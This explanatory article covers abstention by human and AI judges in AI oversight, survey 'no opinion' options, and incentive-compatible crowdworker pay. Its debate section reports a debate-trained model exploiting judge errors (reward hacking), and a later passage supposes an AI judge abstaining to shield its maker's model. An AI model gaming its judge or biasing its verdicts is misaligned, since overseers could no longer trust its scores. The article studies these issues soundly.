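# Abstention in Human and AI Oversight Judgments

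## What it means for an overseer to abstain

In the oversight of AI, abstention is a judge's decision to give no verdict on a case it was asked to judge. The judge may be a person or another AI system, and the case is usually a piece of AI output, such as a summary to score or a pair of answers to compare. The alternative is forced choice, where the judge must give a verdict even if it cannot tell which one is right. Allowing abstention keeps some guesses out of the results. But the cases a judge skips may be the ones that most needed judging, and a judge can skip a case for reasons other than uncertainty.

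### The judges and their verdicts

Human raters read AI outputs and score or compare them, often for pay. An AI judge is a language model used to do the same work on other models' outputs, usually because it is faster and cheaper. A debate adjudicator, who may be a person or a model, decides between two parties arguing for opposing answers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds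 warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after any of these statements might have been confident but wrong.

Whether that hope holds seems to depend on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI expert argued for one side. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

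Some verdicts are used directly to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one AI player solves a math problem, another criticizes the solution, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solver wins. The researchers sample the judge eight times. If six votes favor the solver, the solver earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward formula has no option for a vote of "cannot tell". Because the model that plays both roles learns from these rewards, it can learn to exploit errors that the judge makes regularly. This happened when there was no critic, and rewards rose while the solutions got worse, whereas the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic.

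Other verdicts become evaluation scores, such as the win rates behind public chatbot leaderboards or the share of a model's outputs that count as toxic. Still others decide whether an output reaches the user. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats this filtering as a yes-or-no decision to allow or suppress each output, and describes forced choice as the format that existing evaluations use.

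### What counts as an abstention

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Answer A says a week of ibuprofen will do no harm, and answer B says never to combine the two. A judge has to say which answer is better.

A rater who declares a tie claims that A and B are equally good, which a pharmacist could show to be false, while a rater who abstains makes no claim about the pair. In practice the two are easy to confuse, because ties can also come from a coarse scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined AI judges that score each answer separately, and found that they gave high scores so freely that ties were very common. If both A and B get 8 out of 10, the judge may have failed to tell them apart.

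The midpoint of a scale means roughly the same as a tie. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a 3 means that A and B are equally good, and it counts toward the average. If two pharmacists give the pair a 5 and a third rater, who knows nothing about either drug, gives it a 3, the mean falls to 4.3. If the third rater had abstained, the mean would have stayed at 5.

A rater might also think both answers are reasonable, an opinion that forced choice hides. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every option they find reasonable. On a task of rating toxic comments, they found that the AI judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. A rater who selects both options is still judging the case, so this is not an abstention either.

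A refusal on policy grounds also gives no verdict, but for a different reason. An AI judge may decline to compare A and B because its operator's rules bar it from assessing medical advice. It would decline even with perfect knowledge of the pharmacology, so the refusal is not evidence that the pair is hard to judge.

A judge can also give a verdict with low confidence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges had to pick one statement and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A judge who picked B with a confidence of 5 had still picked B, and the researchers scored the pick as right or wrong. A designer can later discard all verdicts below some confidence level, which turns them into abstentions. The designer chooses the cutoff, and the judge may not know there is one.

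### Why a judge might abstain

The simplest reason to abstain is lack of knowledge. A rater who has never heard of lisinopril can only guess between answers A and B. A pharmacist might abstain on the same pair because the evidence is insufficient, since the right advice depends on the user's age and whether they have kidney disease, and the user mentioned neither. The pharmacist might also abstain because they think neither answer is correct, with A too relaxed and B too strict.

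Overseers may also abstain for less respectable reasons. A rater may do it to avoid work, since checking two answers against a drug reference takes several minutes and pressing "unsure" takes a second. Survey researchers call a related habit satisficing, which means giving an answer that will pass instead of doing the mental work for an accurate one. Abstention may also serve the interests of the company that built an AI judge. If that company also built the model that wrote the worse answer, an abstention keeps that model from losing the comparison. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a harsher version, in which an operator lowers a model's confidence for chosen groups of people and so denies them service under the pretense of uncertainty.

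A single "unsure" button records all these reasons for abstaining in the same way, although they require different responses. If the rater doesn't know enough, a more expert judge is needed. If evidence is missing, the rater needs to ask the user a question, and if both answers are wrong, a third is needed. Sending the pair to an expert is wasteful if the first rater was merely bored. If the rater has a stake in the outcome, an expert review might reveal that but won't otherwise help.

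Evidence can fail to settle a question in more than one way. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) separates fact-checking cases with too little evidence from cases where good evidence points both ways. Searching for more documents may resolve the first kind of case but will not resolve the second, because no evidence was missing. Xu points out that research on abstention often represents every non-answer with a single reject option and a single confidence scale, which cannot distinguish the two kinds.

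Giving judges a separate button for each reason to abstain would help, but only if they report their reasons honestly. A judge who abstains to save time is unlikely to choose the button for that reason.

### What an abstention costs

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from work on machines that read bank checks. C. K. Chow, an engineer, set it out in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970 and reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). When a numeral was smudged, the machine could record its best guess, which might be wrong, or reject the numeral and leave it for a second scan or a human clerk. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome and showed that the best machine takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

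In the simplest version a correct verdict costs 0, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*. Let *p* be the chance that the judge's best verdict is wrong. Giving the verdict then costs *p* on average:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstaining costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. So the judge should abstain when *p* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a rater leans toward Answer B with 75% confidence, so *p* is 0.25. If *c* is 0.1, the rater should abstain, because a verdict would require at least 90% confidence. If *c* is 0.4, 60% confidence is enough, so the rater should choose B. With two possible answers and *c* above 0.5, the rater should never abstain, because even a coin toss is right half the time. The rule does not require a precise probability. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, note that when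 *c* is 0.2, a judge needs to know only that its chance of being right exceeds 0.8.

The value of *c* depends on what happens to the case afterwards. If a pharmacist down the hall can settle the ibuprofen question in a minute, 0.1 may be about right. If the pair joins a queue that takes two weeks to clear, 0.4 may be closer. Passing a skipped case to a stronger or better informed judge is called escalation. Quick and reliable escalation makes a low *c* realistic.

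Sometimes abstaining has the same consequence as giving a verdict. Suppose the judge must approve or block Answer A before the user sees it. If the system sends out answers that have no verdict, abstaining has the same effect as approving, including the same expected harm. If the system holds those answers back, abstaining has the same effect as blocking. In either case the judge gains nothing by abstaining, however unsure it is. Debate training raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide what reward each player gets when the judge declines to pick a winner.

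Errors may also differ in severity. Chow observed in 1957 that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. Similarly, wrongly endorsing Answer A could put someone in the hospital, while wrongly endorsing B might leave them with a headache. Suppose the first mistake has a loss of 5, the second a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of 0.4. If the judge is 80% confident in A, the expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for choosing A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for choosing B, so the judge should abstain. If both mistakes had a loss of 1, choosing A would have an expected loss of only 0.2, and the judge should choose it.

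### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

When a judge can abstain, its coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. Its selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

A hypothetical rater compares 100 pairs of answers. The rater has a 5% chance of being wrong on each of 60 easy pairs, 25% on each of 20 harder pairs, and 45% on each of the 20 hardest. Under forced choice, the expected errors for the three groups are 3, 5 and 9, or 17 in total. The last two columns of the table below add up the penalties for errors and abstentions.

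| What the rater does | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost if *c* = 0.1 | Total cost if *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair | 100% | 17 | 17% | 17 | 17 |
| Skips the 20 hardest | 80% | 8 | 10% | 10 | 16 |
| Skips the 40 hardest | 60% | 3 | 5% | 7 | 19 |

As the rule predicts, skipping 40 pairs is better when the penalty for abstaining is low, and skipping 20 is better when it is high. A rater can get a low selective risk by judging only easy pairs, so a low risk is not an achievement in itself. The rater would have judged 26 of the 40 skipped pairs correctly. Chow pointed out in 1970 that rejection gives up correct answers along with wrong ones, and that this tradeoff gets worse as rejections increase. Here the first 20 abstentions prevent nine errors and the next 20 prevent only five.

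Putting a number on *c* can be hard. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses setting a maximum acceptable selective risk instead and then maximizing coverage. With a limit of 5%, the rater in the example would judge 60 pairs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers a different constraint, limited capacity to handle skipped cases. If the pharmacist has time for only 20 pairs, the rater should abstain on the 20 hardest.

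All of this assumes that the rater is calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. A calibrated rater who claims to be 95% sure about each of the 60 easy pairs will get about 57 of them right. If the rater makes the same claim but gets only 48 right, skipping the 40 hardest pairs at *c* = 0.1 leads to a total penalty of 16 instead of 7. The rater would have done better to abstain on all 100 pairs, for a penalty of 10.

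But a rater can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which pairs to skip. For example, a rater who reports 83% confidence on every pair and is wrong on 17 of 100 abstains on every pair when *c* is 0.1 and on none when *c* is 0.4. In both cases, this rater has a higher total loss than one who can tell easy pairs from hard ones. Rabanser proves a related result for AI classifiers, that adjusting confidence scores cannot fix a bad ranking of cases if the adjustment preserves their order.

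## Survey respondents offered a "no opinion" answer

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether opinion questions should include a no-opinion option. A question about a tax, for example, might offer only "support" and "oppose", or it might add "don't know" or "haven't thought about it". The option keeps guesses out of the results if the people who choose it would otherwise have guessed, but it loses real opinions if people choose it to avoid the effort of working out what they think.

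### Non-attitudes and satisficing

The main argument for the option comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse looked at Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews when asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have been closer to their 1958 answers than to their 1956 ones, but they were about equally close to both. Converse concluded that some people had firm views on the question and the rest answered as if at random. Survey researchers call answers from people with no opinion non-attitudes. On this account, a no-opinion option gives such people an honest answer to choose.

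The psychologist Jon Krosnick was more worried about people who have opinions but still answer "no opinion". According to *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), a careful answer requires respondents to understand the question, search their memory for relevant beliefs, combine these into a judgment and match it to one of the answers on offer. Doing this dozens of times for a stranger is tiring, so some people satisfice, meaning they settle for an acceptable answer that takes less effort. Choosing "no opinion" is an easy way to do this. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is hard and when respondents find this kind of thinking difficult or have little motivation.

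The two accounts differ most clearly on how removing the "no opinion" option affects reliability. If abstainers really have no opinion, they should answer at random, making responses less consistent from one interview to the next. If they are satisficing, they should think the question through and answer about as consistently as anyone else.

The two accounts also make different predictions about tired or bored respondents. Satisficing should increase when people are tired or bored, but neither state changes whether someone has an opinion. Education is a weaker test because both accounts predict more abstention among less educated people, Krosnick's because the work is harder for them and Converse's because they have fewer real opinions.

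### Three surveys with and without the option

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) compared the accounts using nine experiments in three household surveys. In each experiment they offered a no-opinion option to some randomly chosen respondents and left it out for the others, who could still volunteer that they had no opinion.

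In Study 1, the researchers asked people the same questions on two occasions. Offering a no-opinion option raised no-opinion answers by 4.4 to 11.5 percentage points. Over-time consistency averaged .73 with the option and .70 without it, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers calculated that consistency without the option would have been .59 if the would-be abstainers had answered at random.

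Study 2 asked 1,182 people to vote in an imaginary referendum on a program to prevent oil spills, at a price that varied between respondents. Offering the option raised abstention from 4.7% to 17.2%, and the rise was greatest among the least educated people who voted secretly instead of telling the interviewer their choice. People who have thought about the program should be less willing to support it at a higher price, whereas people who vote at random will ignore the price. The votes cast when the option was offered were no more sensitive to price than those cast without it, which suggests that the option did not remove random votes.

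In Study 3, offering a "no opinion" option raised abstention from 6% to 29%. The increase was larger for questions late in the interview and among respondents who put little effort into it. Converse's account has trouble explaining the result for late questions, since an hour of questions may tire people but shouldn't remove their opinions. It can more easily explain the result for effort, because people with no opinion on a subject also have little reason to think hard about it.

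Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering a "no opinion" option may not improve the data and may lose meaningful opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) report in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* that many survey organizations took this advice and stopped offering the option explicitly.

### What random answers would have done

Much of the case against the option depends on the figure of .59 from Study 1, because a small difference between .73 and .70 means little until one knows how large a difference to expect. The reasoning goes as follows:

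1. Take the respondents who had the option, including those who used it.
2. Replace each no-opinion answer with a random choice among the substantive answers. This imitates what the abstainers would have done under forced choice if they really had no opinion.
3. Calculate over-time consistency for the whole group, with real and random answers together. The result is .59.
4. Compare this with the people who never had the option. Their consistency was .70, so most of them cannot have been guessing in the way the simulation assumes.

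A random answer has no correlation with anything. If consistency is treated as a correlation, and random answers vary about as much as real ones, then guesses in a share *q* of the answer pairs lower the overall correlation from .73 to roughly (1 − *q*) × .73.

| Share of pairs containing a guess | Expected consistency |
|---|---|
| None | .73 |
| 4.4% (smallest rise in abstention) | .70 |
| 11.5% (largest rise in abstention) | .65 |
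| 19% | .59 |

If the same extra people abstained on both occasions, and all of them guessed when they could not abstain, consistency should have been between .65 and .70. The actual figure was .70. For consistency to fall to .59, about 19% of pairs would have to contain a guess. This could happen if 10% of people abstained on each occasion and those who abstained the first time were no more likely than others to abstain the second time. But a person with no opinion in one interview will probably have none in the next. If the same 10% abstained both times, the expected figure would be .66, which is much harder to distinguish from .70.

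The price test in Study 2 has a similar weakness. The option attracted an extra 12.5% of respondents. If all of them voted at random when they didn't have it, they would make up about 13% of the votes in the group without the option. Suppose that among people with real opinions, support falls by 30 points between the lowest and highest price. Including the random votes would reduce the fall to 26 points. With 150 people at each of the two prices in each group, the margin of error on that four-point difference would be about 16 points. The option could therefore have removed a good deal of guessing without a detectable increase in sensitivity to price.

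Respondents can also give consistent answers without having had an opinion on the issue beforehand. A man who has never thought about a farm subsidy may oppose it in both interviews because he dislikes government spending. His answer might be useful to an election campaign, since he could vote on the same basis, but a legislator would learn very little from it about what people think of the subsidy.

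The three surveys are good evidence that some people choose "no opinion" to avoid work, but weaker evidence that hardly anyone chooses it because they have no opinion.

### When there is a right answer

Factual questions make it easier to find out what people who say "don't know" actually know, because researchers can push them to answer and count how many are right. *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (Luskin and Bullock, 2011) used two national surveys to test whether discouraging "don't know" reveals a better informed public. On multiple-choice questions, correct answers rose a lot, but mainly because of lucky guesses. If 100 people who would have said "don't know" have to choose among four answers, about 25 will be right by chance. On open-ended questions, where luck helps much less, the gain was real but small.

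*An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith) also found little partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (Jessee, 2015) estimated that people who say "don't know" tend to know even less than people who answer incorrectly. However, *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know".

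The same pattern appears outside the United States. Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* reports experiments from 2021 with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. An explicit "don't know" option increased abstention most on knowledge questions. It lowered the share of correct answers among all responses but raised it among people who gave an answer, so coverage and selective risk both fell. Ghassim suggests that the option made people less likely to guess or look up the answer. He accepts that it causes some satisficing, but concludes that its potential benefits grow as questions demand more thought.

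These results don't refute Krosnick's account of attitude questions. Someone who has never considered a tax can form a view of it in half a minute from what they already believe about fairness and government, but thinking longer won't help them name the chief justice if they never learned the name.

The percentage of "don't know" answers to a question also indicates how confident the other respondents are. In *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021), Graham examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that this percentage explained about half of the variation in confidence between questions. If a third of respondents abstain, many of the remaining two-thirds are probably unsure as well.

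### Obscure issues and uninformed respondents

Krosnick and colleagues collected their data around 1990, by telephone and face to face. Elkjær and Wlezien ran an experiment online in late 2022 with 4,810 Americans. They asked respondents whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight issues, and gave a randomly chosen group a "don't know" button. All respondents could skip questions.

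Respondents who had a "don't know" button pressed it or skipped the question 15% of the time. Those without the button were also allowed to skip, but they skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. On the federal estate tax, 38.5% of respondents chose "don't know", and on capital gains tax, 20% did. On the other six issues, including abortion and the minimum wage, between about 6% and 13% did.

If people without an opinion answer at random when forced to choose, results should move toward an even split. Suppose 70% of people with an opinion support a policy and 15% of the sample guesses. Measured support will be 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 = 67%, a fall of three points. Elkjær and Wlezien found an average shift of one point across all eight issues, which could be due to chance. The largest shift was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates. Anyone who only wants to know which side is ahead among people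 with an opinion can usually leave out the "no opinion" option.

The differences were larger among respondents who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien put 18% of the sample in this group because they got at most one of five factual questions right. With the button, this group's measured support was 5.6 points higher for the infrastructure bill and 7.2 points higher for *Roe v. Wade*, the court decision that had legalized abortion. On the estate tax, uninformed respondents split almost evenly under forced choice, but among those who had the button and still gave an opinion, only 39% wanted to keep the tax. Well-informed respondents' answers barely changed on any of these issues. On border security, capital gains tax and vaccine mandates, the uninformed respondents' answers did not move in the expected direction either.

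The estate tax figures can be checked in the same way as Krosnick's simulation. About 56% of uninformed respondents answered "don't know" on that issue when they could. If all of them had chosen at random when forced to answer, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to 0.44 × 39 + 0.56 × 50 = 45%. It rose to nearly 50%, so random guessing cannot explain the whole shift. Part of it may be due to chance, or the people without an opinion may have leaned toward keeping the tax when they had to choose.

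Elkjær and Wlezien also estimate that 37% of the people who would choose "no opinion" guess when it isn't offered. The share is 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. They suggest that the rest have a preference and would choose "no opinion" to avoid work. If so, each account is correct about some respondents. But the 37% estimate depends on a one-point shift that may be chance, so the true share could be far lower or higher. It also assumes that people who hide a preference have, on average, the same preferences as those who state one.

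Among respondents who gave an opinion, those offered a "no opinion" button were more confident in their answers than those who weren't, especially on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as support for the non-attitude account. But average confidence would also be higher if the people who chose "no opinion" had weak but real opinions, because removing the least confident members of any group raises its average.

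Leaving out a "don't know" option can change the conclusion of a comparison between groups. On both infrastructure and abortion, whether informed or uninformed people seemed more supportive depended on whether the survey offered "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien suggest considering the option for obscure issues and leaving it out for familiar ones, where it mostly reduces the number of respondents who give an opinion.

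Pew Research Center ran similar experiments online in the United States and Australia. When Americans had no way to say they had never heard of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, 34% said they had "some confidence" in him and 42% said "not too much". Adding the option "never heard of this person" lowered these shares by 14 and 17 points, respectively. The shares who had a lot of confidence or none at all barely changed. In Australia, offering "not sure" lowered the share who called Chinese universities "average" from 47% to 33%.

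These results support the non-attitude account, because so many people would be unlikely to have a considered view of Modi and yet claim never to have heard of him. They also suggest that people without an opinion choose a mild answer rather than guess evenly across the scale. In simulations, random answers spread over the whole scale will therefore disturb the results more than real guesses, which stay near the middle. Pew found that offering the option seldom changed how countries compared with one another, and is now inclined to include it in the online part of its international surveys.

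### Opinions people would rather not give

Both accounts assume that abstainers are no more likely to be on one side than the other. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky (1999) found an issue on which this seems to be wrong. A 1992 national survey asked whether the US government should see to it that black and white children go to the same schools. It first asked whether people were concerned enough about the question to favor a side, which let them opt out early. Of all respondents, 35.3% gave no opinion, and 49.4% of the rest supported government action.

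Berinsky suspected that some opponents of integration had kept quiet to avoid looking racist, whether or not racism was the reason for their view. He tested this with a statistical model made of two linked equations. One predicts whether a person will answer, using factors such as political knowledge and how often they discuss politics. The other predicts which side they will take, using factors such as their party and their views on equality. Both also include age, race, income and other personal details. The model then estimates the correlation between the parts of the two outcomes that the equations leave unexplained. Berinsky's estimate was 0.75, with a standard error of 0.22, so people who were more willing to answer than predicted also tended to be more favorable to integration than predicted. Correcting for this lowered estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%.

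This correction is very large, and the direction of the bias is more believable than its size. For support in the whole sample to be 35.9%, only about 11% of the abstainers could have been in favor. If abstainers with no view would have split evenly when pressed, they could make up little more than a fifth of all abstainers, even if all the others were opposed. That share seems low for a question that invited people to say they weren't concerned. The model also relies on assumptions about the unexplained parts of people's behavior, and nobody can check these assumptions directly.

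Berinsky checked the method against the 1989 New York mayoral election, in which David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, after a summer of racial violence. In a poll that ended the day before the vote, Dinkins had 56.4% of the support for the two candidates, and 14% of voters were undecided. He won with 51.2%. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3% for Dinkins without the correction and 51.8% with it. For undecided voters alone to explain the polling error, roughly four in five would have had to choose Giuliani. That is possible, but some voters may have changed their minds, and a single election is a weak test of the method.

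If Berinsky is right, the answers left after dropping abstentions aren't a fair sample of opinion. Removing the "no opinion" option might not help much either, since people embarrassed by their view can give the socially acceptable answer instead.

### Who is watching

In Study 2 of Krosnick and colleagues, more people chose the option when they voted secretly. The satisficing account attributes this to accountability: a person who has to tell an interviewer "I wouldn't vote" may feel more pressure to think about the question first than a person with a secret ballot. But privacy also makes it easier to admit ignorance, so some of the people who voted aloud may have had no more of an opinion than the secret abstainers but been too embarrassed to say so.

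There is good evidence that people hide ignorance from interviewers. For *Middle alternatives revisited*, British interviewers asked people face to face about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Respondents who chose the "neither/nor" midpoint of the scale then had to explain what they meant. The researchers classified between 69% and 84% of these answers, depending on the topic, as meaning that the person had no opinion. People who claimed more interest in politics or science were more likely to use the midpoint this way than to say "don't know" at the start, though on nanotechnology the difference could have been due to chance. This fits embarrassment better than laziness, since interested people presumably feel they ought to have a view.

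A follow-up experiment added an explicit "don't know" to the card that interviewers showed to half of the respondents. This changed neither the number of midpoint answers nor how many of them concealed a lack of opinion. Middle answers did become less common in Pew's mostly online surveys. The different result may be partly due to the absence of an interviewer, though the questions and scales also differed.

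Accountability for mistakes can push people the other way, toward hiding what they know behind "don't know". Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. On two, they again found no sign that people hid knowledge this way. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, respondents did. Brown and Pope's explanation is that these workers regularly face attention checks and other quality controls, and have learned to avoid errors. When only a wrong answer can count against you, it is sensible to say "don't know" even if you have a fair idea of the answer.

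Telling people that someone will check their work could raise abstention if they expect the checker to object to a wrong answer, or lower it if they expect the checker to object to an unexplained "don't know".

### From respondents to paid raters

The main difference between these surveys and AI oversight is that survey respondents mostly report attitudes, while many raters judge facts. A person's view of the estate tax can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers judge the quality of survey answers by their consistency and sensitivity to price. For the ibuprofen question in the previous section, a pharmacist can say which answer is right. Consistency would be a poor measure of quality there, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer is consistent even when that answer is wrong.

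For raters who judge facts from memory, the results of Luskin and Bullock are therefore a better guide than those of Krosnick and colleagues. But raters can often look things up, which survey respondents are not allowed to do. Satisficing does more harm in rating work as a result, because the designer loses correct verdicts that raters could have reached by checking.

The findings on fatigue probably apply to raters too. They may compare answers alone for hours, and their last pairs of the day resemble the late questions in Study 3. A designer who sees abstentions rise through a shift should suspect tiredness before concluding that the later pairs were harder, especially if the order was random.

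Some raters report something like an attitude, for instance when they choose the more pleasant of two poems, and Elkjær and Wlezien's results apply fairly directly to them. Suppose that on an obscure subject, 30% of raters can't tell two models' answers apart and choose at random, while the rest prefer model A 80% of the time. Model A's measured win rate will be 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%. On a familiar subject where only 5% can't tell the answers apart, the same preference will give 78.5%. Model A's lead would look smaller on the obscure subject only because the raters knew less about it.

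Berinsky's problem could also arise in rating work. A rater who finds a joke about an ethnic group harmless may prefer to abstain when asked whether it is acceptable, and the remaining verdicts will make the joke look more offensive than raters privately think it is. Statisticians call this informative missingness, meaning that the cases without a verdict differ systematically from those with one. Adding raters doesn't solve the problem, because the new raters will abstain for the same reason.

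Pay is the other major difference. Most of these surveys had no penalty for wrong answers, whereas a rater's income may depend on answering correctly. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs About Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Some people had apparently been giving the answer that suited their party. The workers studied by Brown and Pope show the opposite risk, because they withheld things they knew for fear of penalties.

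To find out which problem they have, a designer can ask a random sample of abstaining raters to give a verdict anyway, on cases with known answers. If these verdicts are no better than chance, the raters were right to abstain. If 80% are correct, the raters knew more than they were willing to say, like AI models that answer correctly once the "Unknown" option is removed.

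## Crowdworkers paid to skip what they do not know

Workers on Mechanical Turk and similar sites usually earn a fixed amount per completed task, such as labeling a set of photos. A worker who can't identify the breed of a dog in a photo earns as much by guessing as by finding the correct answer, and guessing is faster.

An "I'm not sure" button gives workers a reason to skip only if a wrong answer leaves them worse off than a skip. If a skip earns nothing, workers will guess, even when only correct answers are paid, because a guess might be right. If a skip earns as much as an answer, they can skip every question. But if the penalty for a wrong answer is too heavy, workers will hold back things they know, as they did in Brown and Pope's experiment.

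The designer therefore picks a confidence level, *T*, above which an answer is worth having. A payment rule is incentive compatible if workers expect to earn the most by answering every question on which their confidence exceeds *T* and skipping the rest.

### The double-or-nothing rule

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed a rule of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The designer mixes a few gold questions, whose answers are already known, at random among the others. Workers don't know which ones they are.
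2. The worker answers or skips each question.
3. Pay starts at a small amount. For each gold question, a correct answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, a skip by 1 and a wrong answer by 0.

Suppose a worker's confidence on one gold question is *p*. A skip leaves the pay unchanged, while an answer multiplies it, on average, by

*p* × 1/*T* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*/*T*

This is greater than 1 only when *p* is greater than *T*. With several gold questions, expected pay is the starting amount multiplied by *p*/*T* for each one answered, so the worker should answer when *p* is greater than *T* and skip when it is lower. Any question could be gold, so the same strategy is best for all of them.

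An example task has three gold questions, *T* = 1/2 and a maximum payment of $0.80. Pay starts at $0.10, doubles with each correct gold answer and drops to zero after any wrong one. A worker choosing among ten dog breeds is 90% sure of their answer to the first gold question, 70% sure on the second and 40% sure on the third.

| Gold questions answered | Pay if all answers are right | Chance of that | Expected pay |
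|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.10 | 100% | $0.10 |
| First | $0.20 | 90% | $0.18 |
| First and second | $0.40 | 63% | $0.25 |
| All three | $0.80 | 25% | $0.20 |

The worker does best by skipping only the third question, though this still carries a 37% chance of earning nothing.

### Why one mistake costs everything

Under double or nothing, a worker with two correct answers and one wrong one gets nothing, which may seem unfair. A gentler, additive rule would pay about 27 cents for each correct answer to a gold question, 13 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. This rule is also incentive compatible, but it pays more to people who do no useful work. Someone who skips every question or answers yes-or-no questions at random earns an average of $0.40 under the additive rule and $0.10 under double or nothing. With ten gold questions and the same maximum pay, they would still average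 $0.40 under the additive rule but less than a tenth of a cent under double or nothing.

Shah and Zhou wanted a rule that satisfies what they call the no-free-lunch condition: a worker who attempts some gold questions and gets all of them wrong must receive the minimum payment. The condition sounds mild, but they proved that double or nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that meets it. With a minimum payment of zero, the argument runs like this:

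1. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* must expect the same pay from answering as from skipping. Shah and Zhou show that this has to hold for every combination of results on the other gold questions, so *T* × (pay if correct) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.
2. By the no-free-lunch condition, one wrong answer and two skips pay zero.
3. Now replace one of those skips with an answer. By the equation in step 1, the weighted average of the pay for a correct answer and the pay for a wrong one is zero. Pay can't be negative, so both are zero. Doing the same with the last skip shows that any wrong answer reduces the pay to zero.
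4. If there are no wrong answers, the equation becomes *T* × (pay if correct) = pay if skipped. A correct answer must therefore pay 1/*T* times as much as a skip.

No incentive-compatible rule can also pay the minimum to workers who skip every gold question. Workers who are unsure of everything would get the minimum for skipping, so guessing could not lower their pay. Unless every question is gold, this remains impossible even if the rule only has to work for workers who know at least one answer. Someone who knows a single answer can't be certain that it belongs to a gold question, and so has a reason to guess on other questions.

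Encouraging honest skipping therefore requires paying something even to workers who skip every question, which can tempt workers to do so. For example, a worker who skips everything in 20 seconds for $0.10 earns $18 an hour, while one who works for five minutes for an expected $0.25 earns $3 an hour. The proof assumes that workers maximize their pay for the task, but a worker with many tasks to choose from may care more about pay per hour. Adding gold questions reduces the payment for skipping everything.

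### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested their rule on Mechanical Turk in 2013 with nine tasks. Workers picked out the Golden Gate Bridge among photos of bridges, named dog breeds, matched flags to continents, identified textures and sorted names by whether the person had led the United States, India or Canada. They also transcribed license plates, audio clips and two blurry texts.

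For each task, 35 workers worked under each of three payment schemes, for a total of 945 worker-task pairs. The first group had no skip option and earned a fixed bonus for each correct gold answer. The second could choose "I'm not sure" and was paid by the multiplying rule. On the bridge photos, for example, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by 50% with each correct gold answer, so *T* was 2/3. The third group could also mark answers as "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure". On the bridge task, a wrong answer marked "moderately sure" halved the bonus instead of reducing it to zero.

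Workers in the second and third groups had much lower error rates on the questions they answered, and total spending was similar or lower in most tasks. Slides for *Double or Nothing* give figures for three tasks with equal budgets. Workers chose "I don't know" on 20% of the bridges, and errors fell by 75%. On dog breeds they chose it 25% of the time, and errors fell by 60%. On a transcription task they also chose it 25% of the time, and errors fell by 50%.

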